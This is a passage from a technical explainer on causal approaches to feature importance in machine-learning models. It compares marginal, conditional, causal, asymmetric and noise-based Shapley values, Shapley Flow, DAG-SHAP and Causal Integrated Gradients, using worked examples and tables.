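$$\text{Forecast} = \text{constant} + 184\,U_S + 23\,U_T - 5\,U_H$$

where $U_S$, $U_T$ and $U_H$ are the noise terms of season, temperature and humidity. The model doesn't use the season input, but the season noise still has a coefficient, because it changes the temperature by 8 degrees and each degree is worth 23 bikes in total.

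In general, the target is some function $Y = F(N_1, \dots, N_n)$. Let $\psi(Y \mid N_T)$ be the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains on average once we know the noise terms in the set $T$. For a numerical target this can be the variance, and for a discrete one the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The contribution of feature $j$, given $T$, is the further fall in uncertainty when we also learn its noise term:

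$$\text{ICC}(X_j \to Y \mid T) = \psi(Y \mid N_T) - \psi(Y \mid N_T, N_j)$$

Learning the value of a noise term here has a causal meaning. Because the noise is random and independent, $Y$ has the same distribution whether we observe that the noise has a certain value or set it to that value.

The fall in uncertainty can depend on what we already know. Suppose the target is the product of two independent noise terms, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its variance is 1. Knowing one of the terms tells us nothing about the product, and knowing the other as well removes all the uncertainty. Janzing and colleagues therefore average over all orders with the usual Shapley weights:

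$$\text{ICC}^{\text{Sh}}(X_j \to Y) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\,\text{ICC}(X_j \to Y \mid T)$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. In the product example each feature gets 1/2. The values always sum to the total uncertainty about the target.

To apply this to a trained model, we add its output to the graph as a variable, with an arrow from every input the model uses. The output is an exact function of the inputs, so it has no noise term, and the features together account for all of its variance. If the target were the actual number of rentals, it would have a noise term, which would account for the variance that the features don't explain.

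The rental forecast is a plain sum of noise terms, so the order makes no difference. Let the temperature noise have a standard deviation of 6 degrees and the humidity noise one of 8 points:

| Feature | Variance from its noise | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Season | 184² × 1 = 33,856 | 62% |
| Temperature | 23² × 36 = 19,044 | 35% |
| Humidity | 5² × 64 = 1,600 | 3% |
| Total | 54,500 | 100% |

If we had replaced the temperature mechanism with an independent draw, temperature would have accounted for 23² × 100 = 52,900, or 97%, of the variance. That figure includes all of the 33,856 due to season.

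Causal Shapley values use ordinary interventions and don't achieve the same separation, since they give some credit even to a feature that merely copies its cause. Randomising a feature while holding its direct causes fixed does give a copy zero credit, but Janzing and colleagues show that the result can then change abruptly when a negligible causal influence is removed. Let $X_3$ be 1 if exactly one of two fair coins, $X_1$ and $X_2$, shows heads. If $X_1$ influences $X_2$, however weakly, we must hold $X_1$ fixed. $X_2$ then determines $X_3$ completely, so its influence is about one bit. If we delete the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$, we no longer hold $X_1$ fixed, and the influence of $X_2$ drops to zero.

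### Counterfactual explainability

Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, arrived at a closely related measure from the study of twins. Imagine that a person had a non-identical twin with a fresh draw of genes and exactly the same environment. The more their heights would differ, the more of the variation in height is due to genes. The same comparison works for any set $S$ of features in a causal graph. Redraw their noise terms, keep all the others, and see how much the target changes:

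$$\xi(S) = \frac{\text{Var}\bigl(F(N) - F(N'_S, N_{\bar S})\bigr)}{2\,\text{Var}(F(N))}$$

The 2 is there because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw. For the rental forecast, this gives the same 62%, 35% and 3% as before.

The two measures differ when noise terms interact. In the product example, redrawing either term alone can change the output as much as redrawing both, so each feature has an explainability of 1, while the Shapley version gives each 1/2. Gao and Zhao count the interaction in full for every feature involved, and can also report it separately. The features' totals may therefore add up to more than 100%.

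The same example shows how much the result depends on the causal graph. Suppose $W_1$ and $W_2$ look like independent fair coins with values ±1, and the model multiplies them. If neither influences the other, each explains all of the output. But the data would look the same if $W_2$ were produced by multiplying $W_1$ by a noise term belonging to $W_2$. The model's output would then equal that noise term, so $W_1$ would explain nothing. If $W_1$ were instead produced from $W_2$ in the same way, $W_2$ would explain nothing.

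Gao and Zhao applied the measure to the incomes of American adults in 1994 and 2018. In their graph, sex and race influence education, and all three influence income. In most age groups, the three features together explained 10–15% of the variation in the logarithm of income. Education explained the most (5.4–15.7%), sex explained 1.3–9.3%, and race explained little or nothing. About a third to a half of the figure for sex came from its interaction with education, so the financial return on education seems to differ between men and women. Most of the variation was left unexplained because the target was people's actual income. Two other ways of estimating the equations gave considerably different results, so the percentages are uncertain.

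### What the graph and the data leave open

Even an analyst with the correct graph and unlimited data may not be able to calculate these measures, because different equations can produce the same data. Janzing and colleagues use encryption as an example. A message bit and a random key bit determine an encrypted bit, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Without the key, the encrypted bit looks unrelated to the message, so the equation "encrypted bit := random noise" would fit the data equally well. The message contributes half a bit under the true equation and nothing under the alternative. Janzing and colleagues consider this difference desirable, because the message did contribute to the encryption even if nobody without the key can tell. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help an analyst choose between the equations.

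Knowing the model exactly doesn't solve the problem either. Gao and Zhao consider a target that simply equals $W_2$, which could be the output of a very simple model. $W_1$ is +1 or −1, and $W_2$ is equally likely to be one above or one below $W_1$. Two equations fit this description, with $E$ a further fair ±1 noise term:

| Equation | If $W_1$ had been −1 and not +1 | Explainability of $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|
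| $W_2 := W_1 + E$ | $W_2$ would be 2 lower | 1/2 |
| $W_2 := W_1 + W_1E$ | $W_2$ would have the opposite sign | 1 |

Under the Shapley version of intrinsic contribution, the shares of $W_1$ would be 1/2 and 3/4. We cannot decide between the equations by experiment, because we never see the same case with both values of $W_1$.

One solution is to assume that a case keeps its rank, so a day that is unusually warm for January would also have been unusually warm for July. Gao and Zhao prove that this assumption, known as *comonotonicity*, makes their measure unique for a given graph and distribution. The assumption holds whenever the noise is additive, as in the rental equations. An analyst can then predict each feature from its causes by regression and use the prediction errors as the noise.

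Intrinsic contributions also change when the graph leaves out ancestors. If the analyst drops season from the rental graph, season's variation becomes part of the temperature noise, and temperature's share rises from 35% to 97%. Gao and Zhao give the example of a television presenter who reads out a weather model's forecast. If the graph omitted the model, the presenter would seem to be an excellent forecaster. Janzing and colleagues regard this sensitivity as unavoidable, since we can't identify what a feature inherited without knowing what it inherited from.

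Leaving out a variable in the middle of a chain can also change a feature's importance. Suppose the target is the product of three fair ±1 noise terms, one each for a cause, an intermediate variable and the target itself. The Shapley version gives the cause 1/3. If we remove the intermediate variable, its noise merges with the target's, and the cause gets 1/2. Gao and Zhao's measure gives the cause 1 in both cases. More generally, they prove that adding intermediate variables doesn't change the total for a set of features that includes all its own ancestors. In the income data, their estimates for sex were broadly the same whether or not the graph contained education.

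Both measures assume that the noise terms are independent, which rules out hidden common causes. They also describe variation across all cases, so the rental manager can't use them to explain why one forecast was low. Sun and colleagues make this objection to intrinsic contributions, and add that a graph and observed data generally don't determine the noise terms. Assigning credit to the graph's arrows also separates what a feature inherited from what it added, and it works for single predictions.

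### Credit for arrows

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021), in *Shapley Flow*, treat each arrow as a channel that carries a feature's value to whatever depends on it. Every channel first carries the value from a background case, and opening it lets through the value from the case being explained. The arrow's credit is the resulting change in the output, averaged over the permitted orders of opening the channels.

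For each order, the algorithm runs a *depth-first search*, which follows one path to the output before going back to try another. Whenever the search reaches the output, every arrow on the current path gets credit for the change. The order in which the search takes the arrows leaving each variable is random.

Compare the January Tuesday with an imaginary summer day on which every noise term is zero. The summer day has a temperature of 20 degrees and a humidity of 65.2%, and its forecast is 394 bikes higher. Tuesday has humidity noise of +5.2, so we add that noise to the graph as a separate source. Because the model and the equations are linear, every order gives the same credit:

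| Arrow | Change it carries | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Season → temperature | −16 degrees | −368 |
| Temperature → forecast | −16 degrees | −320 |
| Temperature → humidity | +9.6 points | −48 |
| Humidity noise → humidity | +5.2 points | −26 |
| Humidity → forecast | +14.8 points | −74 |

The credit that flows into a feature equals the credit that flows out. Temperature receives −368 from the season and passes on −320 directly and −48 through humidity. The arrows crossing any cut that separates the sources from the forecast sum to −394. A cut just before the forecast gives −320 to temperature and −74 to humidity, as marginal perturbation would with this background case. A cut just after the sources gives −368 to season and −26 to the humidity noise, as asymmetric Shapley values would. Wang and colleagues call such a cut an *explanation boundary* and count everything beyond it as the model.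 On this view, the two methods explain different models, and only the one explained by asymmetric Shapley values includes the links between features.

Shapley Flow is provably the only scheme that satisfies versions of Shapley's axioms at every boundary and gives an arrow in the causal graph the same credit whichever boundary we choose. In a test on linear models, it had zero error for both direct and indirect effects, while marginal Shapley values were exact only for direct effects. The test checked the method's logic, since no single score per feature could match both effects when they differ.

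In a more informative example, Wang and colleagues used health survey data on 9,932 people and a tree model that predicts survival. They compared a 40-year-old with a background person aged 35. The marginal value for age was 0.10 and the asymmetric value was 0.16. The arrows in their causal graph showed that the difference came partly from an effect of age on blood pressure. The conditional value was −0.26, as though being older lowered the risk of death. Because the 40-year-old had low blood magnesium, conditional sampling tended to draw ages above 40, so setting age to its actual value lowered the predicted risk. Wang and colleagues drew the causal graph themselves and admit that it is oversimplified, but the conditional value's negative sign doesn't depend on it.

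#### DAG-SHAP

Sun and colleagues also give credit to arrows, but they want one score per feature, with the scores adding up to the whole gap. In the rental example, the credits leaving the features don't add up to the gap, because season's −368 is counted again in the credit leaving temperature. Their method, DAG-SHAP, fixes the arrows one at a time. Once an arrow is fixed, its target uses the actual value of its source, while any arrow not yet fixed carries a random value. An arrow into a feature must be fixed before the arrows out of it, so the feature gets credit only for what it adds to what it inherits from other features. A feature's score is the sum of the credits of its outgoing arrows, averaged over all permitted orders.

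Their example has a feature $X_1$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a feature $X_2$ equal to $X_1$ plus independent noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The output is the larger of the two features. They explain the output for (1, 2) relative to the output of 0 for (0, 0). Setting $X_1$ to 1 raises the expected value of $X_2$, and therefore of the output, to 3/2. Setting $X_2$ to 2 instead raises the output to 2.

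| Method | Credit for $X_1$ | Credit for $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value-setting, $X_1$ first | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| Value-setting, $X_2$ first | 0 | 2 |
| Value-setting, average | 3/4 | 5/4 |
| DAG-SHAP, every permitted order | 3/2 | 1/2 |

Value-setting ranks $X_2$ higher because, when $X_2$ comes first, it gets the part of its value that came from $X_1$. DAG-SHAP reverses the ranking.

The size of the reversal, however, is due to the starting point. The calculation starts from an output of 0 but lets the noise in $X_2$ take its average value of 1/2 as soon as $X_1$ is fixed, so $X_1$ gets credit for 1/2 that it didn't add. Elsewhere in the paper, Sun and colleagues start from the average output, which here is 1. From there, DAG-SHAP gives 1/2 to each feature, and value-setting gives 1/4 to $X_1$ and 3/4 to $X_2$. DAG-SHAP's equal split makes sense because $X_1$ and the noise in $X_2$ are both 1/2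 above their averages, and the output is their sum. So the example shows that value-setting gives $X_2$ too much intrinsic credit, but not that $X_1$ should get three times as much as $X_2$.

Their experiments have a similar problem. In a simulation with four features, the mean error of DAG-SHAP for a neural network was 6.84, compared with 19.80 for marginal values, 58.75 for causal Shapley values and 78.92 for asymmetric ones. Sun and colleagues measured these errors against values they obtained by splitting each feature with several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, calculating asymmetric values for the copies and adding them up. DAG-SHAP also did best against this benchmark on two real datasets. These results confirm that the algorithm computes what it should, but a critic of DAG-SHAP's rule would not accept the benchmark, because it uses very nearly the same rule.

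Sun and colleagues fault Shapley Flow for assuming that only features without causes can contribute anything of their own. The criticism holds for a graph without noise terms, but in their experiments Wang and colleagues added a noise source to every feature. Sun and colleagues left Shapley Flow, the closest rival to DAG-SHAP, out of their comparison because every feature in their data had a contribution of its own.

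### Following the graph with gradients

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (October 2026) separates inherited from added changes in models with thousands of inputs. It extends *integrated gradients*, a method for neural networks and other smooth models. The original method moves all inputs in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values. At each small step, it multiplies each input's movement by the model's sensitivity to that input, and adds up the products.

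The causal version splits each feature's movement into a part that its causes explain and a residual, $x_i = c_i(\text{causes}) + h_i$. The residual plays the role of the noise term. With $F$ for the model, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$R_i = \int \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,dh_i + \sum_{j}\int \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial c_j}{\partial x_i}\,dx_i$$

where the sum covers the features $j$ that $i$ directly influences. The first term is the direct effect of what the feature itself added, and the sum is its indirect effect.

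In the comparison between the summer day and the January Tuesday, season gets −320 for its effect on temperature, and humidity gets −26 for its residual. Temperature has no residual, but it still gets −48 for its effect on humidity, even though the change in temperature came from season. This happens because the formula follows indirect effects for only one step. An extended version follows them for two steps, which moves the −48 to season and leaves temperature with 0. The attributions add up to −394 in both versions.

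#### Tests on simulated and real data

The first test used random causal graphs with 100 to 1,000 features. The target was a weighted sum of a randomly chosen fifth of the features, plus noise, and the researchers trained a linear model to predict it. They defined the correct importance of a feature as the change in the expected output when an intervention moves it from its baseline value to its actual value, with the features that have no causes held at their actual values. The test compared only how the methods ranked the features. For features without causes, the rankings from *Causal Integrated Gradients* were almost perfect, and those from causal Shapley values were nearly as good. Integrated gradients and conditional Shapley values did much worse.

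Features without causes inherit nothing, so setting their values targets the same quantity as intrinsic credit. For features with causes, the benchmark counts the effect of the whole value, including the inherited part, which the residual leaves out. The method still ranked the full set of features better than the competing methods did. Its narrow lead over causal Shapley values may be partly due to sampling, because the test estimated those values from only ten random orders, and from four on the largest graphs.

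The second test was a simulation of developing cells in which a known network of *transcription factors*, proteins that switch genes on or off, drove the activity of about 2,400 genes. A neural network predicted how far each cell had developed. On a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one 100, the best version of the method scored 98 at finding the driving factors. Reversing a quarter of the arrows among those factors lowered the score to 79, and reversing three quarters lowered it to 51. Adding false arrows lowered the score by at most four points, probably because their weights in the fitted equations were close to zero.

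The third test used real blood cells, some of which had been exposed to interferon-beta, a protein that triggers defences against viruses. A network predicted which cells had been exposed, and the causal graph came from a database of known gene interactions. *Causal Integrated Gradients* ranked the transcription factors that respond to interferon higher than two standard methods did. But the genes whose activity differed most between exposed and unexposed cells made up 34–52% of its top ten, depending on the cell type, compared with 94–100% for the standard methods.

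Those genes lie downstream of the transcription factors, and the network may well rely on them for its predictions. The method gives much of their credit to the factors that control them. This helps a biologist looking for the origin of the response, but it could mislead an engineer who wants to know which inputs the network uses. The paper advises against using the method to debug a model.

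## One model worked under every rule

The methods have so far appeared with different models and data, so it is hard to tell how much of a difference between two importances comes from the rule alone. A model with two features is small enough to work through under every rule. Let

$$X_1 := N_1, \qquad X_2 := 0.8X_1 + 0.6N_2, \qquad f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_2$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent noise terms with a standard normal distribution. Each feature then has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The model ignores $X_1$, which affects the output only through $X_2$, just as season affected the rental forecast only through temperature.

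We explain the model's output at $x = (1, 1.4)$, where both noise terms equal 1. The output is 2.8 and the average output is 0, so the two features share 2.8 units of credit. The model is an exact formula and we know the distribution of the features, so none of the differences below come from extrapolation or sampling error.

### Credit for one prediction

Only one of the four values of $v(S)$ depends on the rule:

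| Features held at their actual values | Marginal | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1$ | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| $X_2$ | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| both | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

When we hold $X_1$ at 1, marginal sampling still draws $X_2$ from its overall distribution, which has mean 0. Conditional sampling draws $X_2$ from cases with $X_1 = 1$, where its mean is 0.8, so the expected output is 1.6. The intervention $do(X_1 = 1)$ also gives 1.6, because changing $X_1$ changes $X_2$.

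$X_1$ adds nothing when it comes second, so averaging over the two orders gives it half of $v(\{1\})$. Asymmetric Shapley values allow only the order that puts the cause first, so they give $X_1$ all of $v(\{1\})$. Noise-based attribution divides the output among the noise terms instead of the features. Substituting the equations into the model gives $1.6N_1 + 1.2N_2$, and both noise terms equal 1 in this case.

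| Rule | Credit for $X_1$ | Credit for $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 2.8 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Causal (value-setting, both orders) | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Asymmetric (cause first) | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Noise-based | 1.6 | 1.2 |

So $X_1$ is irrelevant under the first rule and the more important feature under the last two.

### The same data from a different graph

Now reverse the arrow:

$$X_2 := M_2, \qquad X_1 := 0.8X_2 + 0.6M_1$$

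with new standard normal noise terms $M_1$ and $M_2$. The features have the same joint distribution as before, and the model and the case are also the same. Marginal and conditional values depend on nothing else, so they stay at (0, 2.8) and (0.8, 2.0).

The other three rules now all give (0, 2.8). Setting $X_1$ to 1 no longer affects $X_2$, so the interventional $v(\{1\})$ falls from 1.6 to 0. The asymmetric order now starts with $X_2$, which receives the full 2.8. Written in terms of the noise, the output is $2M_2$, so the noise in $X_1$ contributes nothing.

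A hidden common cause $Z$ could also produce the same joint distribution, for example through

$$X_1 := \sqrt{0.8}\,Z + \sqrt{0.2}\,E_1, \qquad X_2 := \sqrt{0.8}\,Z + \sqrt{0.2}\,E_2$$

with $Z$, $E_1$ and $E_2$ independent and standard normal. Setting $X_1$ again leaves $X_2$ alone, and the causal values are (0, 2.8). Noise-based attribution is unavailable without $Z$ in the graph, because the noise in $X_1$ is then correlated with the noise in $X_2$. If the analyst adds $Z$ as a variable, $X_1$ gets nothing and the 2.8 goes to $Z$ and $X_2$. But how much goes to each depends on how strongly $Z$ influences each feature. In linear models with this joint distribution, $Z$ could account for anything from 64% to 100% of the variance of $X_2$.

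### Four graphs compared

Heskes and colleagues made the same comparison in general form. Their model is $f = \beta x_2$, the features have mean 0, and the expected value of $X_2$ given $X_1 = x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$. They considered four graphs that produce the same distribution of the features:

- **Chain:** $X_1$ influences $X_2$, as season influences temperature in a bike-rental model.
- **Fork:** $X_2$ influences $X_1$. Their example is a model that predicts hotel occupancy from the season ($X_2$) and ignores the temperature ($X_1$).
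- **Confounder:** a hidden cause influences both features.
- **Cycle:** each feature influences the other.

Only three ways of sharing the credit ever occur. $X_1$ gets nothing, or half of the indirect effect $\alpha\beta x_1$, or all of it, and $X_2$ gets whatever is left of $\beta x_2$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 2$ and the case above, their table becomes:

| Graph | Marginal | Conditional, all orders | Conditional, causes first | Causal, all orders | Causal, causes first |
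|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | (0, 2.8) | (0.8, 2.0) | (1.6, 1.2) | (0.8, 2.0) | (1.6, 1.2) |
| Fork | (0, 2.8) | (0.8, 2.0) | (0, 2.8) | (0, 2.8) | (0, 2.8) |
| Confounder | (0, 2.8) | (0.8, 2.0) | (0.8, 2.0) | (0, 2.8) | (0, 2.8) |
| Cycle | (0, 2.8) | (0.8, 2.0) | (0.8, 2.0) | (0.8, 2.0) | (0.8, 2.0) |

The first two columns are constant because their rules don't use the graph. Heskes and colleagues object that conditional values credit $X_1$ even in the fork and the confounder, where changing $X_1$ would not change $X_2$. This is a fault only if the credit is meant to describe the effect of changing $X_1$.

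Putting causes first corrects the conditional values for the fork but not for the confounder, because a hidden common cause puts neither feature first.

The same thing can happen when the analyst knows only some of the arrows. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) derive formulas for asymmetric values with conditional sampling, where a gene variable drives a disease-state variable and a third feature is correlated with both in an unknown direction. If we add such a feature $X_3$ to the chain, with a correlation of 0.5 with each of the others and a value of 1 in this case, and the model ignores it, their formulas give 1.31 to $X_1$, 1.11 to $X_2$ and 0.38 to $X_3$. If a hidden cause produces the correlations of $X_3$, changing $X_3$ would not affect the output, and its causal value would be 0.

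In the chain, the two causal columns differ although they use the same graph and the same $v(S)$. Heskes and colleagues think the right choice may depend on the context. They cite a theory that people judge causes by imagining several scenarios, which suits averaging over all orders. They also cite theories that people mostly blame the first cause when events happen in sequence, which suits putting causes first. None of these theories is a reason to think that one column describes the model better than the other.

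### When the model uses both features

Conditional and causal values are equal in the chain only because the model ignores $X_1$. If instead $f = x_1 + 2x_2$, the output for the same case is 3.8.

| Rule | Chain ($X_1 \to X_2$) | Fork ($X_2 \to X_1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (1, 2.8) | (1, 2.8) |
| Conditional | (1.24, 2.56) | (1.24, 2.56) |
| Causal | (1.8, 2.0) | (0.44, 3.36) |
| Asymmetric and noise-based | (2.6, 1.2) | (−0.12, 3.92) |

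The new differences come from $v(\{2\})$. In the chain, conditioning on $X_2 = 1.4$ gives $X_1$ an expected value of 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12, which raises $v(\{2\})$ from 2.8 to 3.92. Setting $X_2$ by intervention does not change the distribution of its cause, $X_1$, so the interventional value stays at 2.8.

In the fork, $X_1$ gets a credit of −0.12 even though it is above its average and has a positive coefficient. Given $X_2 = 1.4$, we would expect $X_1$ to be 1.12, but it is 1, so its own noise lowered the output by 0.12. The marginal credit is 1 because it is measured from the overall average of 0.

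For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and a chain in which $X_2$ rises by $\gamma$ for each unit of $X_1$, van de Wiel and colleagues give the asymmetric values as

$$\phi_1 = x_1(\beta_1 + \beta_2\gamma), \qquad \phi_2 = \beta_2(x_2 - \gamma x_1)$$

They point out that $\phi_1$ is the total effect that a standard mediation analysis would find, with $\beta_1 x_1$ as the direct part and $\beta_2\gamma x_1$ as the indirect part. $\phi_2$ is $\beta_2$ times the part of $X_2$ that does not come from $X_1$. This is why asymmetric and noise-based values agree here. They also agree for larger linear models with linear mechanisms if the graph is complete and has no hidden common causes or cycles.

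### Importance over the whole dataset

For the first model, $f = 2x_2$, we measure global importance as the mean squared change in the output. If the outcome equals the model's output plus independent noise, this is the same as the rise in squared error that permutation importance measures.

Shuffling $X_1$ changes nothing, so its importance is 0. Shuffling $X_2$ replaces it with an independent draw. The difference between the old and new values has a variance of 2, and the coefficient of 2 multiplies this by 4, so the importance of $X_2$ is 8. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) proves the general result that if the outcome is a sum of separate functions of the features plus noise, a feature's permutation importance is twice the variance of its own function.

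In the chain, redrawing $N_1$ and letting $X_2$ respond changes the output by 1.6 times the difference between two standard normal draws. The mean square of this change is 2 × 1.6² = 5.12. Redrawing $N_2$ instead gives 2 × 1.2² = 2.88. The two add up to 8, which is the mean squared difference between the outputs for two unrelated cases.

Suppose we instead cut $X_2$ off from $X_1$ and draw it from its overall distribution. Its importance is then 8, because the draw also replaces the variation that $X_2$ inherited. $X_1$ has no causes to cut, so it keeps its 5.12. The two importances now add up to 13.12, with the inherited 5.12 counted twice. Whether that is a mistake depends on the purpose. Janzing and colleagues mention their earlier measure of a single arrow's strength, which feeds the arrow an independent copy of its source. They designed it to ignore whether the source inherited its variation,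 since it measures what the arrow transmits.

Causal Shapley values also have a global version, which divides the fall in uncertainty about the output among the features as we set them to values from the data. In the chain, the variance of the output is 4 with no features set, 1.44 with $X_1$ set, and 0 with $X_2$ set. Averaging each feature's reduction in variance over both orders of setting them gives 1.28 to $X_1$ and 2.72 to $X_2$. The table doubles these numbers to put them on the same scale as its other values.

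| Procedure | Chain | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one column (marginal) | (0, 8) | (0, 8) |
| Redraw one feature given the other (conditional) | (0, 2.88) | (0, 2.88) |
| Set features, average over orders | (2.56, 5.44) | (0, 8) |
| Redraw the noise terms | (5.12, 2.88) | (0, 8) |
| Cut from causes and redraw | (5.12, 8) | (0, 8) |

In the chain, conditional permutation gives $X_2$ an importance of 2.88, the same as redrawing its noise, because $X_1$ is both the only other feature and the only cause of $X_2$. It gives $X_1$ zero, so neither feature gets the 5.12 that they share. In the fork, it still gives $X_2$ only 2.88, although $X_1$ has no effect on $X_2$ there.

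### An arrow of zero strength

Asymmetric values can be unstable in a way that doesn't appear in the linear examples. Heskes and colleagues use the exclusive-or function, which returns 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the features are independent fair coins and the output to explain is 1. The average output is 1/2. Knowing only one feature leaves the average at 1/2, and knowing both raises it to 1. Whichever feature comes second therefore adds 1/2, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/4.

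Adding an arrow of zero strength from $X_1$ to $X_2$ keeps the features independent and changes no value of $v(S)$, so the marginal, conditional and causal values stay at (1/4, 1/4). But the asymmetric rule now allows only the order with $X_1$ first, so its values change to (0, 1/2).

To see what happens as an arrow fades, Heskes and colleagues make the two features equal with probability $(1+\epsilon)/2$ and explain the case (0, 0), whose output is 0. The theoretical values are:

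| Rule | Credit for $X_1$ | Credit for $X_2$ | At $\epsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $-\frac14 + \frac{\epsilon}{4}$ | $-\frac14 + \frac{\epsilon}{4}$ | (−0.20, −0.20) |
| Conditional | $-\frac14 + \frac{\epsilon}{4}$ | $-\frac14 + \frac{\epsilon}{4}$ | (−0.20, −0.20) |
| Causal, $X_1 \to X_2$ | $-\frac14$ | $-\frac14 + \frac{\epsilon}{2}$ | (−0.25, −0.15) |
| Asymmetric, $X_1 \to X_2$ | $0$ | $-\frac12 + \frac{\epsilon}{2}$ | (0, −0.40) |

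As $\epsilon$ approaches 0, the causal values approach the marginal ones, while the asymmetric values approach (0, −1/2). Heskes and colleagues also trained neural networks on 100 data points at various strengths, with 100 runs at each strength, and found the same discontinuity.

The jump occurs only if the inputs interact. In the linear example, the asymmetric credit for $X_1$ is $2\gamma x_1$, which shrinks smoothly to 0 as the arrow weakens. If an analyst is unsure whether a weak arrow exists, the order therefore matters little when the model is nearly additive, but it could matter a great deal when the inputs interact strongly.

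The jump also doesn't depend on how we fill in the missing features. In the exclusive-or example, a causes-first order gives (0, 1/2) under marginal sampling too. Van de Wiel and colleagues say that marginal values are the same with or without a restriction on the order, which is true of their linear models but not of this example.

### When the rules agree

All the rules give the same Shapley values if the features are independent and the graph has no causal links among them. Holding some features then doesn't change the distribution of the others, whether we ignore the held values, condition on them or set them by intervention, so there is only one $v(S)$. The graph also allows every feature order, and each feature depends only on its own noise.

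Attribution methods can disagree even when the features look independent. Gao and Zhao's two coins look independent even if $X_1$ helps to produce $X_2$. With the exclusive-or function, the influence of $X_1$ then cancels out of the output. When the output is 1, noise-based attribution gives (0, 1/2), while marginal, conditional and causal values are still (1/4, 1/4).

Marginal and conditional values can agree even when the features are dependent. In the exclusive-or table, they are equal at every $\epsilon$ because the errors from assuming independence happen to cancel when averaged over feature orders.

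Each disagreement between two rules has its own source:

| Rules | Source of the disagreement |
|---|---|
| Marginal and conditional | Statistical dependence between features |
| Marginal and causal | One feature's influence on another |
| Conditional and causal | Dependence that runs from an effect back to its cause, or through a hidden common cause |
| Causal and asymmetric | A causal order that excludes some orders, when a feature's contribution depends on which features came before it |
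| Asymmetric and noise-based | Interactions between noise terms in the output |

*Shapley Explanations*, a review of these methods, notes that independent features are rare in practice, if they exist at all. But when the dependence is weak, some of the rules can assign similar importances. Heskes and colleagues trained a small neural network to distinguish healthy people from patients with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. Its inputs included the number of copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, and the level of amyloid beta, a protein involved in the disease. They assumed that APOE4 influences amyloid beta, which in turn influences two other markers.

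The features depended on each other only weakly, so the marginal and causal values were quite similar. The asymmetric values still separated people with different numbers of APOE4 copies more clearly, because they attributed the gene's indirect effect through amyloid beta entirely to the gene.

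## What interventional importances require: graphs, identifiability and computation

In the two-feature example we knew the graph, the equations and the distribution of the noise. An analyst at the rental firm has only a trained model and a table of past days. What she has to add depends on the importance she wants:

| Importance | What it requires besides the model |
|---|---|
| Marginal | Background rows |
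| Conditional | The distribution of the missing features given any set of held features |
| Asymmetric | A causal order, at least a partial one, and the conditional distributions |
| Causal | A causal graph or an ordering of groups, and the distribution of each feature given its causes |
| Noise-based | The full structural equations with their noise terms |

*Causal Integrated Gradients* also needs a graph, but it needs only a prediction of each feature from its causes, not the feature's full distribution given those causes.

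With enough days on record, the analyst could estimate any conditional distribution as closely as she liked. The last three rows also require causal information, which more days of the same kind usually can't provide.

### What the data leave open

Data contain some evidence about the causal graph. Suppose $A$ and $C$ are independent but become dependent once we know $B$. If there are no hidden variables, this pattern points to $A \to B \leftarrow C$. Now suppose $A$ and $C$ are dependent but become independent once we know $B$. The chain $A \to B \to C$, the reversed chain and the fork $A \leftarrow B \to C$ all produce this pattern, so tests of independence cannot distinguish them.

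Assumptions about the form of the equations can help recover the graph. Let $X_1$ be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let $X_2$ be $X_1$ plus independent noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. If we predict $X_2$ from $X_1$, the errors have the same spread everywhere. If we predict $X_1$ from $X_2$, the spread varies, which shows that this direction is wrong. For example, when $X_2 = 2$, $X_1$ must be 1, but when $X_2 = 1$, $X_1$ can take any value between 0 and 1. The LiNGAM algorithm uses such asymmetries to recover the graph when all equations are linear, the noise terms are independent and not Gaussian, and there are no hidden common causes. *FADO* notes that the direction is generally not recoverable when the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian.

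Experiments can establish which way an arrow points, but even they don't determine the full structural equations that noise-based importances need.

### Hidden common causes

A quantity is *identifiable* if the graph and the joint distribution of the observed variables determine its value. Hidden common causes can make a quantity unidentifiable even when the analyst has drawn every arrow correctly.

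In the earlier example, the model is $f = 2x_2$, the case is (1, 1.4) and the features have a correlation of 0.8. If $X_1$ influences $X_2$ and a hidden variable influences both, this correlation equals the effect $\gamma$ of $X_1$ on $X_2$ plus the association that the hidden variable produces. Setting $X_1$ to 1 gives $X_2$ an expected value of $\gamma$, so the causal Shapley values are $(\gamma,\ 2.8 - \gamma)$. The same data are consistent with values of (0.8, 2.0), (0.3, 2.5) or (0, 2.8).

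Some hidden causes do not prevent identification. If the analyst knows that neither feature influences the other, she can set $\gamma = 0$ and obtain the values (0, 2.8). The ID algorithm takes a graph with the hidden causes marked and determines whether a given effect is identifiable. The analyst must still know where the hidden causes act, because the calculation runs even if she leaves one out of the graph. *Causal Integrated Gradients* includes the influence of an omitted common cause in a feature's residual and counts it as that feature's direct effect.

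### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

Jung and colleagues introduced *do-Shapley values* in 2022. They use the value function

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

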